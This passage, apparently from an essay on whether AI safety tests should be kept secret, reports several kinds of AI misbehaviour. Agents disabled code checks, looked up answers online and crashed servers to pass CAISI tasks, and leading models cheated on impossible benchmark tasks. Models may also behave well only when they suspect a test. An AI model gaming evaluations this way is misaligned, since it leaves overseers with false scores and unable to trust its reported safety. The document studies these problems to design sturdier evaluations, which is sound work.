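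The study used about 1.3 million conversations and covered 20 kinds of bad behaviour. OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-5.4 before release and compared them with what happened afterwards. It also made retrospective predictions for earlier models. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

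The replayed conversations were also hard to recognise. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to say whether various transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use.

| Source | Labelled as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Traditional tests | almost 100% |

The difference between two of these rates gives a minimum for the total variation distance between the sources. For the traditional tests, this minimum is about 0.95, enough to guess the source correctly 97% of the time when both are equally likely. For the replayed conversations, it is only 0.003, but the true distance could be larger because another model might distinguish the sources better than GPT-5.2 did.

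Agents are harder to test this way because replaying their work could change real files or send real messages. OpenAI used another AI model to imitate the tools, and gave it the original session and a copy of the files from that time. A program that tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Before OpenAI gave the model this material, the figure was 11.6%.

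This method fits Kerckhoffs's principle unusually well. OpenAI has published how it works, and a model with full information about it still seems to have trouble telling a replay from the original. But the test isn't secret from the developer, who owns the conversations and runs it.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. OpenAI tried 100,000 of them from WildChat. Predictions based on these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to be useful, but any developer can download WildChat and train on it, so an outside evaluator who wanted realistic, secret prompts would need a private supply of real conversations.

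### Situations too rare to replay

Real conversations seldom include the situations that worry safety researchers most. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a model that wrote a billion messages would misbehave 5,000 times. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of including at least one example. OpenAI therefore continues to use deliberately difficult tests for rare and serious risks.

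Those tests are recognisable partly because the situations are rare. Suppose a model has ten million real conversations in a month, and one of them offers a genuine opportunity for blackmail. In the same month, evaluators run 1,000 blackmail tests. A model that knew these figures and came across such an opportunity would correctly put the odds of being in a test at 1,000 to 1, even if the evaluators had copied the real case word for word.

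In principle, the score could still be informative if the test closely copies real cases. A model that behaved well in the test because it suspected one would be just as suspicious in the real case, and behave just as well. A blackmail test therefore only has to look like a real opportunity for blackmail, not like an ordinary conversation. But there are hardly any real cases to copy, so someone has to invent the scenarios, and the model may notice details that the writer got wrong.

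## What does secrecy cost the test itself?

A safety test can contain serious mistakes, such as a question with two right answers or a grader that marks a safe response as dangerous. Anyone can spot these mistakes in a public test and complain. Far fewer people see a private test, so its mistakes may last longer.

### Why security engineers want strangers to look

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI researchers can learn from security engineers' long experience with secrecy. Like the dissenters in Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote, they concede that a hidden design can be harder to attack. But nobody knows how to build a perfect system, and keeping a design secret doesn't remove its flaws. A criminal may still find them, while the people who would have reported them are less likely to look. Other designers also can't learn from mistakes they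 never hear about.

Companies therefore offer bug bounties, inviting strangers to attack their products and paying them for reports of flaws. NIST chooses encryption methods through competitions in which every entrant must publish its full design. People who find a flaw usually report it privately to the owner, then publish it after allowing time for a repair.

Hall and colleagues use "anonymised" data as an example of the value of outside attacks. Organisations published Netflix viewing histories and census records with the names removed, and researchers identified people in them. Some experts had voiced doubts much earlier, but organisations took the risk seriously only after these demonstrations.

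Hall and colleagues also acknowledge limits. Open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix the flaws promptly, and those who benefit from free software often have little incentive to do that work. Another limit, specific to AI, is that publishing a metric can make it easier to game, as with Bucknall and colleagues' classifier. Reading a marking scheme can raise a student's marks in the same way. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security, where reading the design of a good lock doesn't open it.

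### Who searches a closed system

Security engineers' distrust of secrecy rests mostly on experience. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to see whether it also follows from the incentives of people who look for flaws. In their simplest model there are two searchers and two systems. Good searchers report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, while bad ones exploit or sell it. The open system costs nothing to examine, and the closed one costs k. A searcher who values a find at V does better to choose the closed system if

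V × (chance of being first there − chance of being first on the open system) > k

Suppose the searchers are equally skilled, and each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will choose the closed system. Each then has a 90% chance of being first on the closed system and a 60% chance on the open one. Examining the closed system costs $10,000. A criminal who could sell the flaw for $100,000 has an expected gain of $30,000 from choosing the closed system, which is more than the cost. A researcher who would get a $10,000 reward has an expected gain of only $3,000, and stays with the open system. If one searcher in five is a criminal, the 20% estimate is correct, and only criminals examine the closed system.

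Park and Park's proof for this simple model requires the bad searcher's reward to be at least twice the cost of looking, since otherwise the closed system may not be worth attacking. They then extend the model to many searchers with different skills and motives. In every version, someone who finds a flaw in a closed system is more likely to be bad than someone who finds one in an open system.

That comparison covers only flaws that somebody finds. A closed system may also escape attack because nobody looks, so Park and Park's argument depends on there being enough searchers to make this rare. Their estimates assume that one searcher in five is bad. If bad searchers value finding a flaw twice as much as good ones on average, between 6 and 28 searchers are enough, depending on the other assumptions. If they value it only about 5% more, the number needed ranges from 15 to 4,303. These are upper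 limits, and the true numbers may be much lower.

The result also assumes that at least some good searchers can examine an open system at no cost. If every searcher faced a small cost, the result could in theory fail when there are very many searchers, though Park and Park expect it to hold in realistic cases.

### A developer and a private grader

In a safety test, the bad searcher is a developer who would use a flaw in the grader to raise its score, and the good one is a researcher who would report it. For flaws that raise scores, the assumption about rewards seems to hold, because a better score can help sell a product, while the researcher gets a publication at best. But developers have good reason to complain about flaws that lower their scores. If evaluators correct only what developers complain about, the flaws left in a private test will tend to be ones that raise scores.

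In the model, looking at the test is equally hard for everyone. In an ordinary private test, however, the prompts pass through the developer's own servers, while an outside researcher can't see them at all. This makes secrecy look worse than it does in the model. A sealed enclave that returns only a total score puts the developer in almost the same position as the researcher. The developer could still experiment, for instance by adding a disclaimer to every answer to see whether the score improves, but it would need repeated submissions to learn much.

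The model fits worst on the number of searchers, because only a few companies may have any chance of examining a private test. Suppose an open test attracts ten searchers on average, one in five of them bad, while half of those who get a look at a private test are bad. If all are equally skilled and their number varies at random, the chances for a single flaw are roughly these:

| Test | Average number of searchers | Exploiter finds it first | Reporter finds it first | Nobody finds it |
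|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 20% | 80% | almost 0% |
| Private, poorly guarded | 2 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Private, well guarded | 0.2 | 9% | 9% | 82% |

Poor secrecy more than doubles the chance that an exploiter finds a flaw before the developer does, and good secrecy cuts that chance by more than half. The developer's difficulty in finding flaws can therefore be a defence.

But an undiscovered flaw does more damage in a test than in most software, because a wrong answer key distorts scores from the first day, while a security hole in a web browser does no harm until someone finds it. If the test is well guarded, the flaw will most likely remain and nobody will know the scores are wrong.

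Park and Park's model leaves out the system's owner. An evaluator can examine its own test at any time, so how much secrecy harms the test depends heavily on how well the evaluator examines it.

### Mistakes in public coding tests

In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real bugs in open-source software, and small programs then check each repair. OpenAI created it in 2024 because an earlier version had too many unfair tasks. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

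OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review. The company chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the whole test, even if all the others are sound. In one case, the checking program tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name the task had never mentioned, so a correct repair could fail.

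Because the test was public, its answers had also leaked. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their official repairs. The two problems made each other worse, because a model that has memorized the official repair can supply a function name nobody could reasonably guess. OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that had seemed almost impossible.

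OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a panel of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some faults raised the models' scores, because weak checks let incomplete repairs pass.

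Outsiders had found problems too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable after a check of the whole set. The maintainers did not reply to a report of these findings. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Outsiders could discover these problems because the test was open, but Hall and colleagues warn that a report is only useful if someone acts on it.

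### FrontierMath's hidden errors

Expert mathematicians had vetted FrontierMath's problems, most of which are private, and its designers originally estimated that 7% contained errors. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Models had solved 57% of the problems in the first three tiers at least once, and Epoch estimated that repeated attempts would raise this to at most 70%. Allowing cautiously for errors in 10%, it concluded that the remaining 20% were probably beyond current models.

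In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and Epoch thought most of the flags were valid, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. If a third of the problems were broken, they could have accounted for all the problems Epoch had thought out of reach. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in the first three tiers and 88% in the fourth.

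The errors therefore did little harm to comparisons between models, but they made every model look less able than it was. In a test of a dangerous ability, such errors would make models look safer than they are.

This case doesn't prove that secrecy caused the errors or kept them hidden. SWE-bench Verified was public and still had serious faults 18 months after its release, and Epoch found the errors in FrontierMath without publishing the problems. But anyone can check OpenAI's complaint about "get_annotation". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives only the number of corrections in each part, and outsiders can see just 12 of the problems.

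### Agents that find the flaws themselves

An AI agent can exploit a flaw in a test that the agent's developer doesn't know about, because the agent encounters the test directly and can try things out. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman described such cases from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. It doesn't matter whether the model meant to break a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

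The table shows the minimum share of test runs in which cheating led to a successful solution.

| Test | What the models did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looked up answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal (attacks on known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

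The highest rate was on the test that CAISI labels internal. This single case can't establish that private tests are worse, but it does show that models can exploit a flaw that isn't public.

CAISI found these cases by having AI models read the records of its past tests. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several models, given the intended solution, scored each record against a list of known tricks, and CAISI combined their scores. This kind of review works just as well on a private test. But if an evaluator uses a commercial model, the hidden items go to that model's developer, so the evaluator may need to run a model on its own computers.

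Public records revealed other mistakes. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how users of SWE-bench Verified found that agents could read later fixes in a project's stored history. The benchmark's website kept records of earlier submissions, so other people could check how far this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' records that they ran the test without internet access, which CAISI had left on.

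Deliberately impossible tasks can expose cheating without any public records. CAISI's *Background* describes versions of common benchmarks that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on them in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. An evaluator could add a few such tasks to a private test, since any pass on them would point to a loophole or a leak.

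### Reviewers who can keep a secret

An evaluator can show a private test to a few trusted reviewers. In Park and Park's terms, this lets some good searchers examine a closed system at no cost. Paying the reviewers for each flaw they report would also bring their rewards closer to an exploiter's.

Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw and a 1% chance of leaking the test. Three reviewers will all miss the flaw 34% of the time. Ten will all miss it only 3% of the time, but the chance of a leak rises to almost 10%. This assumes that reviewers miss things independently, but people with the same training tend to overlook the same mistakes, which may be one reason three experts per problem weren't enough for SWE-bench Verified.

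The later reviews were more thorough. Unlike the first reviewers, the later ones could also see where capable models had failed, and could ask whether the model or the task was at fault. An evaluator can give its reviewers the same advantage by running the test on a few models before the review starts. CAISI suggests further compromises, such as sharing records for a representative subset of tasks and giving the intended solutions only to people who ask for them.

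### Publishing old questions

Evaluators can also publish items once they have stopped using them. This resembles the security practice of announcing a flaw after a delay, and it lets anyone check the questions and the grading. If outsiders found faults in 30 of 300 retired items, the rate among live items from the same pool would probably be between 7% and 14%. The estimate is valid only if the evaluator chose the retired items at random. OpenAI's 59.4% came from problems that a model had struggled with, so it doesn't apply to the whole test.

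Retired items reveal the style of the next test, as old exam papers did in Texas. Corrections may also come too late if the company has already released the model. And outsiders can't evaluate the grader from retired prompts alone. AILuminate's open practice prompts already let outsiders judge the wording of its hidden ones, but outsiders can't inspect the official grader, which is probably the bigger source of error.

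### Traps that work once

The law professor Peter Swire asked when secrecy helps a defender. His *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004) contrasts the computer experts' saying that there is no security through obscurity with the military warning that loose lips sink ships. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains that his model rates several factors as high or low, including how much attackers learn from each attack. Secrecy helps most when they learn little. A hidden pit may catch the first intruder, but it is much less useful once someone has fallen in and told the others.

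A private test is most like the pit if the evaluator uses it once, on a finished model, and reports only whether the model passed, and least like it if a developer can submit dozens of versions and see a separate score for each hazard.

Dave Aitel, who ran a computer security company, objected to Swire's comparison of physical and computer security. Aitel pointed out that people notice when someone steals their chair but may not notice when someone hacks their computer. The objection applies to tests too, because an evaluator who can't tell whether a developer has copied the prompts doesn't know how much the developer has learned.

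Evaluators may also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to security. Swire's later paper, as summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the wish to beat competitors as a separate motive. A company that sells evaluations may hide its questions because they are its product, or because an audit would embarrass it.

An evaluator who uses a test only once also learns little from it. People found SWE-bench Verified's faults after many models had attempted the same tasks. An evaluator can get some of this experience by trying a new test privately on models whose weights are public, then using it once on the model it cares about. But the trial models are usually weaker than the model under test. On hard problems, they may fail before a wrong answer key would matter, and they may miss loopholes that a more capable agent would find.

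## Which parts of a test must stay secret?

A safety test has several parts besides its prompts, and an evaluator can publish some of them and hide others. Kerckhoffs's principle implies that the evaluator should rely only on secrets that are hard to guess and easy to replace. So it helps to ask, for each part, what a developer could do if they knew it, how easily they could guess it, and how hard it would be to replace after a leak.

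The table below gives rough answers. It lists the item generator and the seed separately. The generator is the program or written brief that produces the items, and the seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so the same program with the same seed always produces the same items.

| Part | What a developer could do with it | How easily it could guess it | Cost of replacing it | Keep it secret? |
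|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Train for the property itself | Very easily | It would be a different test | No |
| Test distribution or generator | Make unlimited practice material | Fairly easily, from old items | High | Only as an extra layer |
| Random seed | Produce the exact items in advance | Practically impossible if it is long and random | Almost nothing | Until the model is final |
| Items | Memorise the right responses | Similar ones easily, exact ones rarely | A few dollars to $1,000 each | Until retirement |
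| Answers | Memorise them, in a test of ability | Trivially in a refusal test | Same as for items | In tests of ability |
| Grader | Filter out whatever it would fail | Partly, from the published standard | Moderate | While it makes mistakes |
| Timing | Supply a safer version for the test | Easily before release, less so afterwards | Almost nothing | After release, if possible |
| Detailed results | Patch the particular failures | Only by experiment | The price of new items | Item by item, until retirement |

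The construct, meaning what the test measures, is the easiest part to justify disclosing. A developer who learns that a test is about violent crime can train its model not to help with violent crime, which is what the evaluator wants.

The date of a test should stay secret because a developer who knows it can run a more cautious model that day. Otherwise, the developer has to run the cautious model every day, which makes it the model the public uses. Keeping the date secret only helps after the model is released, because a developer always knows about a test that takes place before then.

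Developers need detailed results to fix their models, but those results can reveal the test items. If an evaluator reports only a total, the items stay secret but the developer doesn't learn which prompts the model failed. The evaluator should count any failed prompts it shares as published. At the $5 per prompt assumed earlier, replacing 100 of them would cost $500, which is cheap if sharing them gets a dangerous fault repaired.

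### Private content and public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a test into content and design. The content is the questions, the answers, the rule for deciding whether a response is right, and the formula that turns the results into a score. The design is the construct, meaning what the test is supposed to measure, and the evidence that the test measures it. They would keep all the content private and publish all the design.

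Their evidence for hiding content includes an informal experiment with GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones. The older problems had been online long enough to enter its training data, so it had probably memorised the solutions.

They compare their ideal test with several existing ones, including the SAT (an American university admissions exam), SEAL (leaderboards run by the data company Scale AI) and HELM (Stanford's collection of benchmarks).

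| Test | What it hides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Questions in current use | Detailed specifications, and studies of how well scores predict university grades |
| NIST's face recognition test | The images, often even after the test | Protocols, error rates, and differences between demographic groups |
| SEAL | Datasets and scoring thresholds | Broad task categories and a general account of the method |
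| HELM | Some medical items, to protect patients | Nearly everything else, including prompts, responses and scoring code |

Truong and colleagues present the SAT as a good model and say that it keeps its questions confidential partly to prevent teaching to the test. Secrecy may not prevent this, because in the school district that Koretz and Linn studied, new questions in the same style did not reveal that scores were inflated. Teachers can coach pupils from the published specifications without seeing the questions.

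The face recognition test is probably the best case for keeping test content private. Vendors submit their software to NIST, which runs it on a large and varied collection of faces. NIST can say openly what kind of images it uses, because a vendor that prepares by training its software on millions of other faces will probably make it better at recognising faces in general.

Scale AI keeps its SEAL prompts secret and blocks models that may already have seen them, but it also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that the tasks in that data may resemble the tasks in the tests, which would give Scale AI's customers an artificial advantage even if they never saw the prompts.

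The test distribution is hard to place in this scheme. Truong and colleagues praise the SAT's detailed specifications and mark SEAL down for publishing only broad categories, so they seem to want the distribution public, at least in outline. But their *Strategic Evaluation* argues that developers train more broadly when they don't know which tasks a test covers.

They would also keep the scoring formula secret, which Kerckhoffs would not. They argue that Chatbot Arena, for example, encourages developers to optimise for its formula by making public how votes turn into rankings. But the case they cite, Meta's private testing of many versions of a model, would have worked under almost any formula, so a limit on private entries would have been a better remedy. A secret formula would also make it harder for readers to tell what a score means.

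### Telling different people different things

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from ISED, the Canadian government's industry department, says evaluators should publish as much as they can by default, but withhold datasets that contain dangerous information, methods for getting round a model's safeguards, and enough test items to prevent contamination.

How much an evaluator shares depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the results. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need to know exactly how their model failed. Sharing different amounts with each audience is more practical than a single rule for everybody, although in a secret safety test the developer must not see the test items.

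ISED points out that a developer can use released items to generate synthetic training data, and concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of the test, but it doesn't say how large. The number of items released may matter more than the proportion withheld. Suppose a pool of 12,000 prompts contains 100 equally common kinds of request, and the evaluator publishes a random sample. A developer needs only one example of each kind to start making imitations. The chance that a particular kind appears in a sample of m prompts is about 1 − 0.99^m.

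| Prompts released | Share of the pool withheld | Kinds of request revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 39% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| 300 | 97.5% | 95% |

Withholding 97.5% of the prompts stops the developer from memorising those prompts, but the published ones still reveal nearly everything about what the rest are like. AILuminate's open sample has 1,200 prompts. An evaluator who wanted to hide the distribution could publish only a handful of examples, but readers would then have little idea what the test covered.

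The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published joint advice from measurement institutes in ten jurisdictions. Its *Best Practice* warns that a system trained on a benchmark's "contents or formats" may score higher than it would on unseen data, and suggests keeping the questions or the answers private. This protects the contents, but a developer can usually still guess the format.

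### A grader that could become a filter

MLCommons doesn't reveal which AI models make up AILuminate's official grader, what data it trained them on or how it combines their verdicts. According to Ghosh and colleagues, this is because a developer could otherwise use the grader as a guard model, a filter that checks each response before the user sees it. The filter would replace every failing response with a refusal, so the system would get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

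Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1,200 of its 12,000 responses. The grader misses 60 of those violations and wrongly flags 216 harmless responses.

| | Violations reported | Real violations |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 1,356 (11.3%) | 1,200 (10%) |
| With the grader as a filter | 0 | 60 (0.5%) |

The filter has made the system much safer on these prompts, so the developer has done more than cheat. But the system would earn "Excellent", which allows a violation rate of up to 0.1%, even though its true rate was five times higher. The filter might also work much worse on real requests. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the grader was fairly easy to train because it only has to handle a known, limited set of prompts, which also makes it much less useful elsewhere.

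The grader needs to be secret only because it makes mistakes. If it made none, a developer who installed it as a filter would have solved the safety problem. Nobody knows how to build a faultless grader, so hiding this one is a reasonable stopgap, although a strict follower of Kerckhoffs would tell MLCommons to fix its faults instead.

A developer can still imitate the official grader, because the standard is public and so are many of the models that MLCommons considered as starting points. A filter built from these would probably agree with the grader where the grader is right, but it would be less likely to make the same mistakes. A developer would need to copy those mistakes to get a perfect score, so they are the part that needs protecting, and secrecy protects them fairly well.

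Human checks provide a second defence. Ghosh and colleagues report that MLCommons's remedies include a backup grader, with people checking a sample of the results. In the example, people reading 600 randomly chosen responses from the filtered system would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation that the grader had missed.

AILuminate's policy conflicts with ISED's advice that evaluators disclose the version of any model they use as a judge and the prompt they give it, so that readers can see how a score was produced. The three audiences ISED identifies suggest a compromise in which MLCommons could show the grader to a government institute that has no model to sell, and the institute could report how often the grader makes mistakes.

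### Publishing questions but not answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes almost the reverse of AILuminate's arrangement. The questions are public, and the answers are published only as hashes. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always produces the same string, but there is no known practical way to recover the text from the string. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them.

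Experts write questions about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, and hash their answers. An organiser sends the questions to the other experts, who send back their own hashed answers. The organiser keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match. This lets the organiser check that the experts agree without learning the answers. Anyone can then test a model by hashing its answers and comparing the hashes with the experts'.

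An attacker can still guess an answer, hash it and check whether it matches. Bricman therefore recommends a deliberately slow hash function, and suggests settings at which one guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Mixing the question into each hash also prevents an attacker from reusing work from one question on another. An attacker could still find the answer to a yes-or-no question within two minutes. If the answer were one of 1,000 chemicals, trying them all would take about 17 hours on one core, or ten minutes on 100 cores. If a language model could narrow the list to 20 candidates, trying them all would take 20 minutes on one core, although Bricman argues that such a model already has some of the knowledge being tested.

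The questions therefore need obscure answers with only one correct form, such as the standard name of a chemical. The method doesn't suit most tests of conduct, because a refusal to help with a crime, for example, has no standard wording.

Bricman's main aim is to keep dangerous knowledge from readers, and hashes are better at that than at preventing training for the test. A developer with the questions can pay specialists to answer them, then use the published hashes to check which answers are right. The public questions may also draw attention to dangerous subjects, and the method doesn't stop a developer from lying about its score. Hashing does have one advantage over the encryption used for BrowseComp's answers, because there is no key for a model to find.

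### Sealed tests that open after a month

PeerBench, which Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose and have built as a prototype, keeps its items secret only briefly. Volunteers called validators write the tests and put up money that they lose if they cheat. Each round lasts about a month and works like this:

1. Each validator writes prompts and a scoring rule, and publishes a hash of them. Any later change would produce a different hash, so the validator can't quietly swap the questions.
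2. The validator sends the prompts to the models, stores the responses and publishes hashes of those too.
3. A public source of random numbers selects some of the items. The validator reveals them, and other validators check them against the hashes and run them again.
4. At the end of the round, the validators publish all the prompts and responses, and never use them again.

PeerBench only admits models released before the validators started writing the prompts. The developers' servers receive the prompts, but by then the models are finished, and the next round will use different prompts. This timing provides much of the protection that a hardware enclave would, provided that developers don't switch models during the round.

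The rule about release dates is a problem for safety tests, because a test meant to inform a release has to happen before that release. An evaluator could adapt the rule by having the developer commit to an unreleased model first, as with the Fed's timetable.

If every prompt is published after a month, it has to be replaced. At $5 per prompt, monthly tests the size of AILuminate's would cost $720,000 a year. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are scarce and would like to allow some reuse. They also plan to release a summary of the topics and difficulty with each test. Developers could learn a good deal about the next round from this summary and the old prompts. Wohnig and colleagues expect the remaining uncertainty to encourage broader research, but whether it does depends on how much the rounds vary.

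### An exam with no secret questions

Almost nothing about American amateur radio exams is secret. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the organisers to publish the whole pool of possible questions before using it, and to include at least ten times as many questions as one exam needs. It also requires applicants for the entry-level Technician licence to answer at least 26 of 35 questions correctly. The current Technician pool has 409 questions and came into use on 1 July 2026, according to *New Technician Class Question Pool Released* (2025), an announcement from ARRL, the national association for amateur radio. Ham Radio School's *Dissecting Your Technician Exam 2026-2030* explains that the pool covers ten topics, divided into groups of 10 to 14 questions.

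Only the choice of 35 questions is secret. An applicant who memorised the answers to three-quarters of the pool and got every other question wrong would pass about 60% of the time. One who memorised 90% would almost always pass.

In 2008 a radio amateur, Michael Mancuso, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to raise the minimum size of the question pool from ten times the length of the exam to 50 times, which would be 1,750 questions for the Technician exam. Mancuso argued that online practice exams let people memorise the pool "without fully comprehending the subject matter", in the words of the FCC (2009). The FCC refused, and ARRL's *FCC Denies Petition to Increase Size of Amateur Radio Question Pools* (2009) reports two main reasons. The exam is meant to show whether someone can operate a station properly, not whether they understand the material, and Mancuso had offered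 no data to show that licence holders knew less than they should.

The first reason is better than it sounds. One question in the new pool is about the hazard of rapidly charging or discharging an unprotected battery. A person who remembers the answer knows something useful, even if they learned it by rote. Memorising a pool amounts to knowing the subject when the pool covers most of what people will need and they can use the answers as they remember them. Memorising isn't enough when they have to apply a principle to a new case, as with Pythagoras's theorem in the Massachusetts exam.

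Some AI tests could meet these conditions. An evaluator could publish a test that asked for the emergency telephone number in every country, and the score would still be accurate if a model had memorised all the answers. But a developer can't list every request for help with violent crime, because people can phrase these requests in endless ways.

Language models also memorise much more easily than people do. A person may find it easier to learn how radios work than to memorise 409 answers, so a large public pool of questions gives people some reason to study properly. A model can learn stock responses to thousands of prompts, so a published pool would need to cover nearly everything that mattered.

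Publishing the pool early also leaves time to fix mistakes. The organisers of the radio exam first released the new questions in December 2025. According to NCVEC's *2026-2030 Technician Question Pool Public Release* (2025), a revised version dated February 2026 changed the wording of four questions, more than four months before any exam used them.

### A public generator with a secret seed

An evaluator can publish the method for making test items without publishing the items. Suppose it releases a program that writes scenarios for AI agents working in offices. For each scenario, the program picks one of 20 jobs, one of 10 temptations, one of 10 obstacles and one of 20 kinds of people who could get hurt, which gives 40,000 possible combinations. To run a test, the evaluator chooses a seed, which the program uses to produce 1,000 scenarios.

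The seed has to be hard to guess. If it were a number from 1 to 1,000, the developer could run the program 1,000 times and see every possible test in advance. A seed of 128 random binary digits has about 340 billion billion billion billion possible values, too many for anyone to try.

The evaluator could also wait until the developer has submitted its final model, then take the seed from a public source of random numbers like the one PeerBench uses for its audits. The seed wouldn't exist until then, so nobody could leak it beforehand. Nobody could accuse the evaluator of choosing an easy test, either. A seed is also easy to replace, so in all these respects it works like a proper cryptographic key.

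But the developer can still run the public program with seeds of its own and train on all 40,000 combinations. Whether that matters depends on how many of the situations an agent will really meet are ones the program can produce. Suppose the model fails 20% of the time before training. Afterwards it fails 1% of the time in situations the program covers and 18% of the time in others. If the program covers a share c of the relevant situations, the failure rate in use is

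c × 1% + (1 − c) × 18%

| Share of situations covered | Failure rate on the test | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | about 1.9% |
| 50% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 1% | about 16% |

With 95% coverage, the test satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle quite well. The score is within a percentage point of the true value, even though the developer knew everything except the seed and trained as hard as it could. The score is badly wrong with 10% coverage, although the seed is just as secret. An evaluator who wanted a failure rate in use of no more than 2% would need the program to cover at least 94% of the relevant situations. Coverage also means that the scenarios look like real work, since a model that recognised the program's style might behave well only in the test.

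Hiding a narrow program would help at first. If the developer couldn't train on its output, the model would fail 20% of the time both on the test and in use, so the score would be accurate. But in a single test of 1,000 scenarios, sent through its own interface, the developer would see each job about 50 times and each temptation about 100 times. The developer could then write a similar program, and the evaluator would have to design a new one, so the hidden program would be a poor key after its first use.

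Publishing the program lets outsiders point out omissions and find faults that would otherwise affect many of the test's scenarios. For example, if one of the ten obstacles made a scenario impossible to complete safely, it would spoil about 100 of the 1,000 scenarios.

The evaluator can also check the coverage with a small private set of scenarios that people write without the program, based on incidents or on ideas from people who do the jobs. These would work like the audit items in school exams. A model that fails 1% of the program's scenarios should fail only a few of 200 hand-written ones of similar difficulty if it has learned to behave well, but about 36 if it has learned only what the program covers. The evaluator would have to keep the hand-written scenarios secret and replace them after use, but replacing 200 scenarios is much easier than replacing a whole test.
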